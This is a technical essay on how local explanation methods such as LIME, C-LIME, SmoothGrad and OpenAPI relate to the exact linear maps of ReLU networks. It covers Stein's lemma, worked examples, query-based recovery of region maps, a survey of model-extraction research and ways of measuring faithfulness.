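The limited number of samples also makes the coefficients vary between runs. Garreau and von Luxburg's proof gives a number of samples that is guaranteed to be enough, but that number is too large to be a practical guide. With four bins, it exceeds four billion even for a single feature. In their experiments with 10 and 20 features, 5,000 samples were enough for the average over 100 runs to match the theoretical values closely, though a single run can be further off.

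### C-LIME keeps only the averaging

To find out what averaging across regions does, we need a version of LIME without the other complications. C-LIME, a version for continuous inputs, serves this purpose. It draws samples u₁, …, uₙ from a normal distribution centred on the explained input x, with the same standard deviation σ for every feature. It runs the network on each sample and chooses the intercept a and the slopes b that minimise

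Σᵢ (f(uᵢ) − a − b·(uᵢ − x))².

This is ordinary least squares on the original features, so the entries of b are slopes in the same units as the region map's. C-LIME has no bins, superpixels, ridge penalty or limit on the number of features. It also needs no distance weights, because applying normal weights to normal samples with the same centre has the same effect as reducing σ. Here f is the logit, as it is for the region map.

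When the samples cross regions, some sampling noise remains, but it shrinks with more samples. In the example network, C-LIME's slope for x₁ approaches the exact value of 1 at every input and every σ, whereas binning produces ±1.33 or ±4. Its slope for x₂ still depends on σ, because σ determines how many samples fall in each of the three bands. With enough samples, the fitted slopes approach the averaged slope, the mean of the region maps' slopes weighted by the probability that a sample falls in each region.

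## What a line fitted across several regions estimates

In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) prove the general result behind C-LIME's convergence to the averaged slope. They show that the fitted slope is a covariance, and for Gaussian samples this covariance gives an average of gradients.

### The slope as a covariance

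Let u be a random sample from a normal distribution centred on the explained input x, with covariance matrix C. In C-LIME, C is σ² times the identity matrix. With unlimited samples, C-LIME picks the intercept a and the slopes b that minimise the expected squared error

E[(f(u) − a − b·(u − x))²].

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives a = E[f(u)], because u − x averages to zero. Setting the derivatives with respect to b to zero gives Cb = E[(u − x)f(u)]. The right-hand side is the covariance between the sample and the output, so

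b = C⁻¹ cov(u, f(u)).

For C-LIME, the slope for feature j is therefore cov(uⱼ, f(u))/σ². It is positive if samples with a high value of that feature tend to have high outputs. The argument so far works for any sampling distribution centred on x.

The intercept a, the linear model's prediction at x, equals the network's average output over the neighbourhood. This average generally differs from the network's output at x, so C-LIME does not guarantee that the linear model matches the network at x either.

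### From the covariance to the average gradient

The next step is Stein's lemma, named after the statistician Charles Stein. With a single feature, the samples have the density ρ(t), a bell curve with mean x and standard deviation σ. Differentiating it gives ρ′(t) = −(t − x)ρ(t)/σ². We can therefore replace (t − x)ρ(t) in the covariance with −σ²ρ′(t) and integrate by parts, as *Time-Reversible Bridges of Data with Machine Learning* (2024) does:

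cov(u, f(u)) = ∫ (t − x) f(t) ρ(t) dt = −σ² ∫ f(t) ρ′(t) dt = σ² ∫ f′(t) ρ(t) dt.

Integration by parts also produces the term f(t)ρ(t) at the two ends of the line. This term vanishes because a ReLU network's output grows at most linearly, while the bell curve ρ(t) falls off much faster. Dividing by σ² leaves E[f′(u)], the average slope over the samples.

With several independent features, the same argument works for one feature at a time. We hold the others fixed, apply the lemma along that line, and then average over the values of the others. Correlated Gaussian features reduce to this case after a change of coordinates, so the result holds for any invertible C:

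b = C⁻¹ cov(u, f(u)) = E[∇f(u)].

A ReLU network's gradient is constant within each region. If region r has slopes Aᵣ and contains a sample with probability Pᵣ, the expectation becomes a sum:

b = Σᵣ PᵣAᵣ.

This is the averaged slope. The sum requires f to be the logit. If C-LIME explains the probability instead, b is still the average gradient, but the sigmoid makes the gradient vary within each region.

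SmoothGrad is an explanation method that averages the network's gradient over many Gaussian samples. Agarwal and colleagues proved that SmoothGrad and C-LIME converge to the same slopes if they sample from the same distribution. C-LIME uses only the network's outputs, so a user without the weights can estimate the same slopes.

Han and colleagues compare C-LIME and SmoothGrad by the error each minimises. C-LIME finds the linear function whose outputs have the smallest mean squared difference from the network's. SmoothGrad does the same for slopes, because it averages the network's gradients and a mean minimises squared deviations. With Gaussian samples, both methods give the same slopes.

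### Why kinks do no harm but jumps do

The integration by parts still holds even though a ReLU network has no gradient where it bends. Along a line on which only one feature varies, the network's output is made of straight pieces. Integrating by parts on each piece gives a boundary term, the value of f(t)ρ(t) at the right end minus its value at the left end. At a kink, the left piece adds f(t)ρ(t) and the right piece subtracts it, and these terms cancel because the function is continuous. The missing derivative at the kink does not affect the integral, because a single point contributes nothing to it.

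At a jump, the terms do not cancel but leave the size of the jump times the density at that point. For a step function that equals 0 below x and 1 above it, the derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, so SmoothGrad returns a slope of 0, while C-LIME's slope approaches 0.40/σ. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) likewise notes that averaging gradients gives the correct gradient of the smoothed function for a ReLU but gives zero for a step function.

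Agarwal and colleagues' theorem is therefore too general as written. They state it for any function, and their version of Stein's lemma requires only that the derivatives exist almost everywhere and have a finite average size. The step function satisfies both conditions, but the conclusion is false for it. The lemma also requires absolute continuity, which means that the function equals the integral of its slopes along almost every straight line. In *SmoothHess*, Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023) note that ReLU networks have this property because their steepness is bounded around every point.

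The theorem therefore holds for ReLU networks, but it fails for models such as random forests, whose outputs change only in jumps. *Avoiding Kernel Fixed Points* (2020), a paper on infinitely wide networks, gives a version of the lemma with generalised derivatives, which include a spike at each jump. The equation then holds for these models too, but SmoothGrad would still miss the spikes, because ordinary gradients do not contain them.

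Agarwal and colleagues also compared the two methods on simulated data, company bankruptcies and online shopping sessions. The two methods' slopes moved closer together as the number of samples grew, and they agreed closely at about 100 samples. The networks in this test used ELU, an activation function that is normally smooth at zero, so the support for this agreement in networks with kinks comes from the proof.

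### The example at five widths

The example network's slope for x₂ is 0, 1 or −2, depending on the band. The explained input (1, 0.5) lies halfway between the two boundaries, so a sample is equally likely to fall beyond either one. That probability is p = Φ(−0.5/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The averaged slope for x₂ is therefore

p × 0 + (1 − 2p) × 1 + p × (−2) = 1 − 4p.

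| σ | Samples beyond each boundary | Samples between the boundaries | Averaged slope for x₂ | C-LIME's prediction at (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.25 | 2.3% | 95.4% | 0.91 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 15.9% | 68.3% | 0.37 | 1.42 |
| 1 | 30.9% | 38.3% | −0.23 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 40.1% | 19.7% | −0.61 | 0.35 |

At every width σ, the region map's slope for x₂ is 1 and the network's output at this input is 1.5. The averaged slope for x₂ is zero at σ ≈ 0.74, where p is a quarter, and negative at larger widths. It approaches −1, the average of 0 and −2, as σ grows without limit. The averaged slope for x₁ is 1 at every width because every region map has that slope.

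The share of samples that stay between the boundaries does not reliably indicate how close the averaged slope is to the exact one. At σ = 0.5, more than two-thirds of the samples have the exact slope of 1, but the average is only 0.37. The samples above x₂ = 1 cause most of this gap because their slope differs from the exact one by 3, compared with 1 for the samples below x₂ = 0.

The fitted line's slopes are averages of the region maps' slopes, but the line is not the average of the region maps. At (1, 0.5), the maps x₁, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − 2x₂ + 3 give 1, 1.5 and 3. Their average, weighted by the shares at σ = 0.5, is 1.66, whereas C-LIME predicts 1.42. The average is higher because it includes the third map's value of 3, but the network uses that map only above x₂ = 1, where its values are lower. C-LIME fits the network's actual outputs there.

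### The slope of a blurred network

The averaged slope is also the exact gradient of F(x), the network's average output over Gaussian samples centred on x. Torop and colleagues describe F as the network blurred by a Gaussian, and cite a proof that SmoothGrad gives the gradient of F. In the example at σ = 1, the slope of −0.23 means that shifting all the samples slightly upwards in x₂ lowers the network's average output by 0.23 per unit.

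Unlike the network, F has no kinks, and it can curve where the network is linear. At σ = 0.5, as x₂ increases from the explained input (1, 0.5), the averaged slope for x₂ falls at a rate of about 0.97 per unit of x₂, although the exact slope is constant within the region. Torop and colleagues use this curvature to measure interactions, meaning how the slope for one feature changes when another feature changes. Averaging the network's second derivatives would not work, because they are zero inside every region and the slope changes only by jumping at the kinks. The second-order version of Stein's lemma therefore fails for the same reason that the first-order version fails for a step function. Torop and colleagues instead estimate the curvature of F from gradients at the samples.

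They also used this method to show that blurring treats the surroundings of an input evenly. They trained a ReLU network to memorise a function of two features with interactions of 5, 3, 12 and −10 in the four quadrants around the origin. The blurred network's interaction at the origin was about 2.5, the plain average of the four, except at very small blurring widths. When they instead replaced each ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth approximation, the interaction was 2.5 only over a narrow range of smoothing. Smoothing individual units therefore does not give the probability-weighted average that blurring the output gives.

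### What happens as the samples close in

Let A₀ be the slopes of the region that contains x. The averaged slope differs from them by

b − A₀ = Σᵣ Pᵣ(Aᵣ − A₀),

where only the other regions contribute. A sample leaves the region only if it violates at least one of the region's inequalities. If the boundary of an inequality lies at a distance D from x, a sample violates it with probability Φ(−D/σ). The total probability of leaving is at most the sum of these probabilities, and each of them shrinks extremely fast as σ falls. In the example, the probability of crossing one of the two boundaries in x₂ drops from 32% at σ = 0.5 to less than one in a million at σ = 0.1.

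The averaged slopes therefore converge to the region map's slopes as σ goes to zero. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) state the same limit for linear fits with any continuous sampling distribution that concentrates on the explained input, if the function is differentiable there. The function is not differentiable at an input exactly on a kink, such as (1, 1). There, half the samples have a slope of 1 in x₂ and nearly all the others have a slope of −2, so the averaged slope tends to −0.5, which matches neither region's slope.

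How small σ has to be depends on how many boundaries are nearby. Whether a sample crosses a given boundary depends only on how far it moves at right angles to that boundary, and the standard deviation of that movement is σ whatever the number of features. The samples' typical distance from x does grow with the number of features d. It is σ√d, or 2.8 for an image with 784 pixels and σ = 0.1. A single boundary at a distance of 2σ puts only 2.3% of the samples outside the region. But a large network has many boundaries, and a hundred at that distance, all at right angles to one another, would put about 90% outside.

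With a ridge penalty, the fitted slopes go to zero as σ shrinks, instead of to the region map's values. Agarwal and colleagues show that adding a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared slopes to the average squared error replaces C⁻¹ with (C + λI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. For C-LIME's samples, this multiplies every slope by σ²/(σ² + λ). LIME's default penalty of 1 applies to the sum of the squared errors, so with 5,000 equally weighted samples it corresponds to λ = 0.0002. Each slope is then 98% of its unpenalized value at σ = 0.1, but a third of it at σ = 0.01.

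### Samples from other distributions

With one feature, the least-squares slope is a weighted average of the local slopes for any sampling distribution with a finite variance, but the weights generally differ from the density of the samples. For a density ρ with mean x, define

K(t) = ∫ₜ^∞ (s − x) ρ(s) ds.

Since K′(t) = −(t − x)ρ(t), the same integration by parts gives cov(u, f(u)) = ∫ f′(t)K(t) dt. K is never negative, and applying the formula to f(t) = t shows that the area under K equals the variance. Dividing by the variance gives weights that integrate to one:

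b = ∫ f′(t) K(t)/var(u) dt.

For a Gaussian, K(t) = σ²ρ(t), so the weight at each point equals the density there. No other distribution has this property.

For samples spread uniformly between x − h and x + h, let t now stand for the distance from x, positive or negative. Then K(t) = (h² − t²)/(4h) and the variance is h²/3, so the weight is

3(h² − t²)/(4h³).

The weighting is a parabola. It gives the local slope at x a weight of 1.5 times its share of the samples, and gives the slopes at the two ends no weight. Changing the slope at a point shifts the outputs of all the samples on one side of it. This tilts the fitted line most when the point is in the middle, and hardly at all when only a few samples lie beyond it.

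Suppose we explain (1, 0.5) with x₂ sampled uniformly from −0.5 to 1.5. A quarter of the samples fall beyond each boundary, so SmoothGrad's average gradient is 1 − 4 × 0.25 = 0. The parabola gives the part beyond each boundary a weight of only 0.156, so the least-squares slope is 1 − 4 × 0.156 = 0.375. Even with unlimited samples, x₂ now has no effect according to SmoothGrad but a positive effect according to least squares.

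*A Stein Identity for q-Gaussians with Bounded Support* (Sklaviadis, Möllenhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends this to several features, for a family of distributions that cover only an ellipsoid around the centre. The least-squares slopes are again an average gradient, but over a new distribution whose density is the original multiplied by R² − s. Here s is the squared distance from the centre, scaled to the shape of the ellipsoid, and R is the ellipsoid's radius on that scale. The new distribution is more sharply peaked, so regions near the explained input count for more than their share of the samples. Densities in this family fall to zero at the edge, but setting the parameter that controls this decline to 0 gives the uniform distribution, and with one feature the formula then reduces to the parabola. The paper also proves that the gradient of the blurred function is still the average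 gradient over the original distribution. SmoothGrad therefore always describes the blurred network, while least squares does so only for Gaussian samples.

If the features are independent but not Gaussian, each feature's slope has its own region weights. With samples spread uniformly over a square, regions near the middle of the range of x₁ get extra weight in the slope for x₁, and likewise for x₂, so no single set of region weights produces both slopes.

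When features depend on each other in a non-Gaussian way, a feature's fitted slope may not be an average of its local slopes. Suppose u₂ is standard normal, u₁ = u₂² − 1, and the network computes ReLU(u₂) + ReLU(−u₂), which equals |u₂|. Least squares gives u₁ a slope of 0.40, although its local slope is 0 everywhere. It also gives u₂ a slope of 0, even though u₂ determines the output. This could happen to a surrogate fitted to real data points. LIME's tabular version avoids it by sampling each feature independently.

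S-LIME, Gaudel and colleagues' variant of LIME, uses Gaussian samples for tables but uniform ones for images. For an image, it draws each superpixel's visibility between 1 − σ and 1 and blends the superpixel with black to match, so a visibility of 1 leaves it unchanged. The original image is therefore at the edge of the sampled range, where the parabolic weight is zero. Most of the weight goes to slopes at visibilities around 1 − σ/2, so the fit describes slightly darkened versions of the image. The fitted slopes still converge to the gradient at the original image as σ shrinks.

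### The neighbourhood that LIME's weights create

With binning off, LIME draws its samples from around the average training input and only then weights them by their distance from the explained one. Fitting a line to weighted samples is equivalent, with enough of them, to fitting it to unweighted samples whose density is the original density times the weight. For one feature, rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the exponent of that product at a sample z is

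−z²/2 − (z − x)²/(2ν²) = −((1 + ν²)/(2ν²)) · (z − x/(1 + ν²))² + a constant.

This is another Gaussian, with centre x/(1 + ν²) and variance ν²/(1 + ν²) for each feature. Stein's lemma therefore applies, so LIME's slopes are the network's slopes averaged over this effective neighbourhood, apart from the effects of the ridge penalty and feature selection.

With 10 features and the default kernel width, the neighbourhood has a variance of 0.85, so it is almost as wide as the training data, and its centre lies only 15% of the way from the average input to the explained one. With 100 features, the variance is 0.98 and the centre lies only 2% of the way. The kernel then has almost no effect, and every input receives nearly the same explanation. These figures are calculated from the default settings described earlier, and a different kernel width or rescaling would change them.

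To see the effect in the example, suppose that x₁ and x₂ are already on this scale, and that the network has further inputs that it ignores:

| Value of x₂ in the explained input | Exact slope for x₂ | LIME's slope, 10 features | LIME's slope, 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 2 | −2 | −0.04 | 0.02 |

The exact slopes for the three inputs are very different, but LIME's are all close to zero. Adding irrelevant features brings LIME's slopes closer together, because the default width grows with the number of features. The copy of the code on Hugging Face has an option, off by default, to sample around the explained input instead, which centres the neighbourhood correctly but leaves it just as wide. With this option and 10 features, LIME's slope at x₂ = 0.5 is −0.17, the averaged slope for σ = 0.92.

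With unlimited samples and no penalty, reducing ν would make the slopes converge to the region map's, since the centre x/(1 + ν²) approaches x and the variance approaches zero. With a finite sample, almost no points land close enough to x to have much weight. With 10 features and ν = 0.1, the 5,000 samples together have, on average, less than a millionth of the weight of the explained input itself, which LIME includes in the regression. One point cannot determine a slope, and the ridge penalty pushes all the coefficients to zero.

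Gaudel and colleagues saw this happen with a random forest trained on wine data, with LIME's binning turned off. At a kernel width of 0.1, LIME's coefficients were all zero. The zeros alone would not show that anything had gone wrong, because a random forest's exact slopes are zero almost everywhere. But the researchers also plotted the weights and found nearly all of the total weight on the explained input, which would leave the regression with nothing to fit, whatever the model.

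They conclude that the width has to control where the samples fall, not just how much they count. *LIME and Neighborhood*, a chapter from LMU Munich, describes the same alternative, which merges the sampling and weighting steps into local sampling. C-LIME samples this way, as does S-LIME for tabular data. With either method, a smaller σ moves all the samples closer to the explained input instead of discarding most of them.

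## Recovering the exact map from samples

A least-squares fit to samples from a single region returns that region's exact linear map, so sampling alone does not distinguish the two explanations. A user without the weights can recover the exact map from queries, provided she can tell when a sample falls outside the region.

### As many queries as unknowns

An affine function of d features has d slopes and an intercept, which makes d + 1 unknowns. Each query gives one linear equation in these unknowns, so d + 1 queries inside a region determine its map unless the points all lie on one hyperplane. Cong and colleagues prove that this exception has probability 0 when the points are drawn uniformly from a cube.

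The example network has two inputs, so three queries are enough. It outputs 1.5 at (1, 0.5), 1.8 at (1.2, 0.6) and 1.5 at (0.8, 0.7). Subtracting the first equation from the other two leaves

0.2·b₁ + 0.1·b₂ = 0.3  
−0.2·b₁ + 0.2·b₂ = 0,

where b₁ and b₂ are the slopes. Both slopes are 1 and the intercept is 0, as in the region map x₁ + x₂.

A classifier that users reach through an API (an interface that accepts inputs and returns predictions) usually returns probabilities, but the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities (the log-odds) gives the difference between the two logits. If y is the vector of probabilities, then for any two classes c and c′ and any input in the region,

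ln(y_c / y_c′) = (A_c − A_c′)·x + (k_c − k_c′),

where A_c and k_c are the slopes and intercept of the logit for class c. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) used equations of this kind to copy models. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) describes the simplest case, logistic regression, where a single affine logit covers the whole input space and d + 1 random queries very probably reveal the entire model. With a ReLU network, the same queries reveal at most one region's map.

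The probabilities determine only the differences between logits, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities, and therefore the prediction, unchanged. Cong and colleagues explain class c by averaging the differences between its slopes and those of each other class. The same queries can be used for every pair of classes.

### One extra query as a test

With d + 1 queries, the equations have a solution even when the samples come from different regions. Suppose we replace the third point above with (1.1, 1.2), which lies above the boundary at x₂ = 1 and has an output of 1.7. The solution then has slopes of about 1.46 and 0.08. It reproduces all three outputs exactly, but both slopes are wrong, even though the network's slope for x₁ is 1 in every region.

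OpenAPI, the method of Cong and colleagues, adds one query to detect such errors. It uses d + 2 points, counting the explained input, and accepts the solution only if a single affine function fits them all. In the example, the first three points gave x₁ + x₂. If the fourth is (1.1, 1.2), that function predicts 2.3, but the network outputs 1.7, so OpenAPI rejects the sample. If the fourth is (1.1, 0.8), the prediction and the output are both 1.9, so OpenAPI accepts it.

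Ordinary least squares would still return slopes of 0.75 and 0.09 for the rejected sample, with an R² of 0.81, which many users would consider a good fit. OpenAPI is in effect C-LIME with uniform samples and a requirement that the fit be perfect.

After a rejection, OpenAPI halves the width of the cube around the explained input and draws a new sample. Suppose that in the example it starts with a square that extends 1 from (1, 0.5) in each direction. Half of this square lies outside the band between x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1, so the chance that all three new points fall in the band is only one in eight. The next square extends 0.5 in each direction and lies within the band, so every sample from it passes. For any input that is not exactly on a boundary, repeated halving eventually produces a cube that fits inside the input's region, and every sample from that cube passes.

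To see why the test works, suppose that one affine function g fits all d + 2 points, and consider one of the random samples. The other d + 1 points already determine g. If the sample's region map differs from g, the sample must lie where the two functions agree, which is at most a flat surface with no volume. The network has finitely many region maps, so there are finitely many such surfaces, and a random point lies on one of them with probability 0. The sample's region map is therefore g with probability 1, and the same argument applies to every random sample.

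OpenAPI does not choose the explained input at random, so Cong and colleagues separately assume that it comes from a continuous distribution. Without that assumption the test can fail. At (1, 1.5) the example network outputs 1, and the map x₁, which holds below x₂ = 0, also gives 1 there. If all three random samples fell below x₂ = 0, OpenAPI would accept x₁ as the explanation and report a slope of 0 for x₂ instead of −2. The probability of this is 1 in 512 if the square extends 2 in each direction, and zero if it extends only 1. Such coincidences are more plausible in data with rounded values.

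Passing the test also does not mean that the map holds throughout the cube. In the example, one sample in eight passes in the first round, even though half of the square is outside the band. OpenAPI therefore gives the user the exact slopes and intercept, but not the inequalities that define where they apply.

### How small the cube has to be

Cong and colleagues tested OpenAPI on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures in the same format. For each, they trained a ReLU network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 256, 128 and 100 units, and 10 outputs, and explained 1,000 test images. They also tested logistic model trees, which split the input space into regions and fit a linear classifier in each. The size parameter r started at 1.0. The last two columns follow from the number of rounds, because r halves after each failure and each round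 takes 785 new queries:

| Model and images | Average rounds | Typical final r | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network, digits | 10.8 | 0.0011 | about 8,500 |
| ReLU network, clothing | 10.3 | 0.0016 | about 8,100 |
| Tree, digits | 8.6 | 0.005 | about 6,800 |
| Tree, clothing | 6.0 | 0.03 | about 4,700 |

For the networks, the final cube is about a thousandth of the pixel range wide. Cong and colleagues define r as half the cube's edge length in the text but as the full length in the algorithm, so the cube's size is uncertain by a factor of two. OpenAPI always finished in under 20 rounds, so r never fell below about four millionths. With access to the weights, ten backward passes would give the same slopes as about 8,000 queries.

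The cubes are small because these networks have 484 hidden units, and a round normally fails if even one of its 785 samples crosses a boundary where the function bends. Ordinary image files have 256 grey levels, about 0.004 apart, so every sample in a cube of the typical final size would round back to the original image. An API that accepts only such files would return the same answer every time, so OpenAPI needs one that accepts fractional pixel values.

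Cong and colleagues used the weights to compute the true regions with OpenBox and confirmed that all the samples OpenAPI accepted were in the explained image's region. Methods with a fixed sampling distance sometimes took samples outside it. One of these methods, ZOO, raises and lowers the value of one pixel at a time by a distance h and estimates each slope from the difference in outputs. At h = 0.0001, at least one of its samples fell outside the region for 0.5% of the clothing images and 1% of the digits, and this happened more often at larger distances. So a distance about a tenth of OpenAPI's typical r is still too large for some images, and a user without the weights cannot know which ones.

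### Why a narrower LIME is not enough

An alternative is to make LIME's neighbourhood so small that its samples almost never leave the region. Cong and colleagues tried this with two versions of LIME that fit the log-odds, one using ordinary linear regression and the other ridge regression. They measured the error as the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true slopes, with the distance h set to 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.00000001. OpenAPI had the smallest errors on all the models and datasets. Ordinary regression did much better than ridge regression, which had large errors throughout. At very small distances, the ridge models predicted the average output for every sample.

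The cause is the ridge shrinkage described in the previous section. With n samples and a total penalty of α, it multiplies every slope by nσ²/(nσ² + α). If the samples come from a cube that extends 0.0011 in each direction, σ is about 0.00064, and a fit to 5,000 samples with LIME's default penalty keeps only about 0.2% of each slope. Keeping 98% would take more than 100 million samples. Removing the penalty takes much less computation than drawing that many samples, and LIME lets the user supply another regression method, according to its documentation.

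A narrow kernel can cause the same collapse on images as on tables. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) analyses a version of LIME for images in which the squared distance is the number of hidden superpixels. With a kernel width of 0.25, hiding a single superpixel reduces a sample's weight to about one ten-millionth, so the penalty outweighs the data. On ImageNet, R² was nearly zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5, so the fitted models were almost constant. This result does not apply to the default settings of LIME's image software, whose cosine distance keeps the weights large. For text, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) finds that a theory without the penalty becomes unreliable at small widths.

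Even without a penalty, the slopes become inaccurate when the distances are extremely small. When the network is almost certain of a class, its probabilities hardly change with the input (softmax saturation). Suppose an API for the example network rounds probabilities to six decimals. At (1, 0.5), raising x₁ by 0.001 changes the probability from 0.817574 to 0.817724, which gives a logit slope of about 1.01, close to the true value of 1. At (9.5, 0.5), the logit is 10 and the same change raises the probability by only 0.00000005. The API returns 0.999955 both times, so the estimated slope is 0.

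Rounding can also cause errors in OpenAPI. If all d + 2 outputs round to the same number, a constant function fits them perfectly, and the test accepts slopes of zero. OpenAPI mostly avoided this problem in Cong and colleagues' experiments because it starts with a large cube and stops at the first one that passes, so its cubes were far larger than the smallest fixed distance they tried, 0.00000001. Starting with a tiny cube would save queries but make these errors more likely.

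The equations also become ill-conditioned as the cube shrinks, meaning that small errors in the outputs cause large errors in the solution. This happens because the samples become nearly identical, leaving the solver with tiny differences between almost equal numbers. Measuring each sample's position from the explained input, in units of the cube's size, removes part of the problem, but the outputs still contain rounding errors, which grow when divided by a smaller distance. In practice, OpenAPI also needs a tolerance for checking whether the equations are consistent. If it is too strict, valid samples will fail because of rounding errors, and if it is too loose, samples that have barely crossed a boundary will pass. In the example, the output at x₂ = 1.001 differs from the value given by the explained input's map by only 0.003.

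### Recovering the whole network

The networks in these experiments date from 2019 and have about 248,000 parameters each, so the results are weak evidence about much larger models. More recent work tries to recover all the weights from queries, which would give every region's map at once. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) points out that exact recovery of a deep network is not an ordinary linear regression problem, even with numerical outputs. OpenAPI can be so simple because recovering a single region's map is an ordinary linear regression problem.

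*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) uses the boundaries that OpenAPI is designed to avoid. The attack searches for inputs where one hidden unit's sum is zero and compares the slopes on the two sides. In the example network, the slopes change from (1, 1) to (1, −2) at x₂ = 1. The difference, (0, −3), is a multiple of (0, 1), the input weights of h₄. This difference does not show which side the unit is active on, because −3·ReLU(1 − x₂) would produce the same change in slope. After recovering the first layer, the attack removes it and repeats the procedure on the next.

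Finding the missing signs originally took exponential time. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) reduced this to polynomial time, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) reports that polynomial-time sign recovery has made it possible to extract a ReLU network with 1.2 million parameters. The attack relies on sharp bends in the activation function, so it does not work with smooth functions such as the sigmoid.

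Some attacks now need only the predicted labels, which are not enough for OpenAPI because it requires the log-odds. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) uses labels alone to extract networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 units, trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random Gaussian inputs. But agreement on random inputs does not establish that a copy has the right slopes at a particular image, and *Extraction meets Distillation* warns that agreement alone does not prove that the weights are correct.

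Numerical precision remains a serious limit. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the polynomial-time attacks typically need 64-bit arithmetic and small or simple networks, and that they do not apply to the larger 16-bit convolutional models it studies. OpenAPI would have similar trouble because standard 16-bit numbers just below 1 are about 0.0005 apart. A bright pixel could therefore take only a handful of values inside a cube of the size that OpenAPI typically needed.

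## Which explanation is more faithful

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the network computes. Researchers test this in at least three ways, and whether the region map or the fitted surrogate is more faithful depends on the test. Pointwise faithfulness is agreement with the network's value and slopes at the explained input. Neighbourhood faithfulness is how well the explanation predicts the network's outputs over a stated sampling neighbourhood, which can be measured by mean squared error. In a third test, used in many experiments, researchers change the features that the explanation ranks highest and measure how much the prediction changes.

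### Two tests with opposite results

At (1, 0.5), the example network outputs 1.5 and has a slope of 1 for both x₁ and x₂. The region map matches the output and both slopes. C-LIME with σ = 1 predicts 1.10, an error of 0.40, and its slope for x₂ is −0.23. The region map is clearly better on pointwise faithfulness.

On samples drawn around (1, 0.5) with σ = 1, the region map predicts the network's outputs with a mean squared error of 2.10, compared with 0.42 for C-LIME. A constant equal to the network's average output would have an error of 1.47, so the region map predicts worse than a constant over this neighbourhood.

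The gap between the two errors follows from how least squares works. With unlimited samples, the errors of C-LIME's line average to zero and have no covariance with any feature. If the line has the value a at the explained input and slopes b, then any other linear function, with value a′ there and slopes b′, has the error

MSE(a′, b′) = MSE(a, b) + (a′ − a)² + σ²·‖b′ − b‖².

In the example, this gives 0.42 + 0.16 + 1.52 = 2.10. The 0.16 comes from the difference between the values, 1.50 and 1.10, and the 1.52 comes from the difference between the slopes for x₂, 1 and −0.23.

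Both results were therefore certain in advance. The region map has no pointwise error because it is the network's own function at that input, and C-LIME has the smallest possible neighbourhood error because it minimises exactly that. The comparison only becomes informative when we test an explanation on a neighbourhood for which nobody fitted it:

| Explanation of (1, 0.5) | Error over σ = 0.25 | Error over σ = 0.5 | Error over σ = 1 | Error over σ = 2 |
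|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region map | 0.004 | 0.19 | 2.10 | 13.19 |
| C-LIME, σ = 0.25 | 0.003 | 0.16 | 1.88 | 12.04 |
| C-LIME, σ = 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.87 | 6.47 |
| C-LIME, σ = 1 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 2.68 |
| C-LIME, σ = 2 | 1.45 | 1.44 | 1.12 | 1.57 |

The region map is almost the best choice at σ = 0.25, where its error is about a sixtieth of the error of the line fitted at σ = 1. It still has a lower error than that line at σ = 0.5, although a third of the samples at that scale fall outside the region. At σ = 2, the region map is by far the worst choice.

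### What a good average can hide

Users often see neighbourhood faithfulness reported as R², the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the line reproduces. C-LIME's R² at σ = 1 is 0.72, but most of that comes from x₁, whose slope is the same everywhere. The line reproduces only 12% of the variation due to x₂, so a user interested in x₂ learns very little from it.

Real classifiers can have the same problem. On the test set of coats and pullovers, the unconstrained network of Chu and colleagues classified 86.8% of images correctly, while logistic regression, a single linear model, classified 83.9% correctly. A linear surrogate could agree with the network on most images and still miss whatever produces the extra 2.9 percentage points of accuracy, which may be why someone chose a network.

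R² can also be too high because LIME calculates it on the samples it used for the fit. Han and colleagues note that, to their knowledge, LIME implementations do not set aside samples for testing, so the linear model can overfit a small sample. In their experiments, they drew 1,000 samples per explanation and kept a fifth for testing.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues prove that no explanation can be accurate over every neighbourhood unless the model is as simple as the explanation. Let ℓ(f, g, x) be the error of an explanation g at the input x, and let G be the set of allowed explanations, here all linear functions. They define the distance between the network and this set as

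d(f, G) = min over g in G of max over x of ℓ(f, g, x).

The quantity d(f, G) is the smallest worst-case error that any linear function can achieve. The theorem states that if an explanation's largest error is small over one neighbourhood, there is always a second neighbourhood over which its largest error is at least d(f, G).

To prove this, we take the second neighbourhood to be the straight line from the explained input to the input where the explanation's error is largest. The largest error on that line is then the explanation's largest error anywhere. This error is at least d(f, G), because d(f, G) is the smallest worst-case error that any linear function achieves.

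To apply this to the example network, we have to limit x₂ to a finite range, because the error of any linear function grows without bound in at least one direction along x₂. Suppose x₂ runs from −1 to 2 and we measure error as an absolute difference. The best linear function has a slope of −1/3 for x₂, and its largest error is d = 0.83. The region map of (1, 0.5) has no error in its own band, but it is off by 3 at x₂ = 2.

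The theorem guarantees very little about any particular explanation. It concerns the largest error at a single input, which may be far from any input the user cares about, and it applies to both the region map and C-LIME. It does support Han and colleagues' view that an explanation can be best only for a specified neighbourhood.

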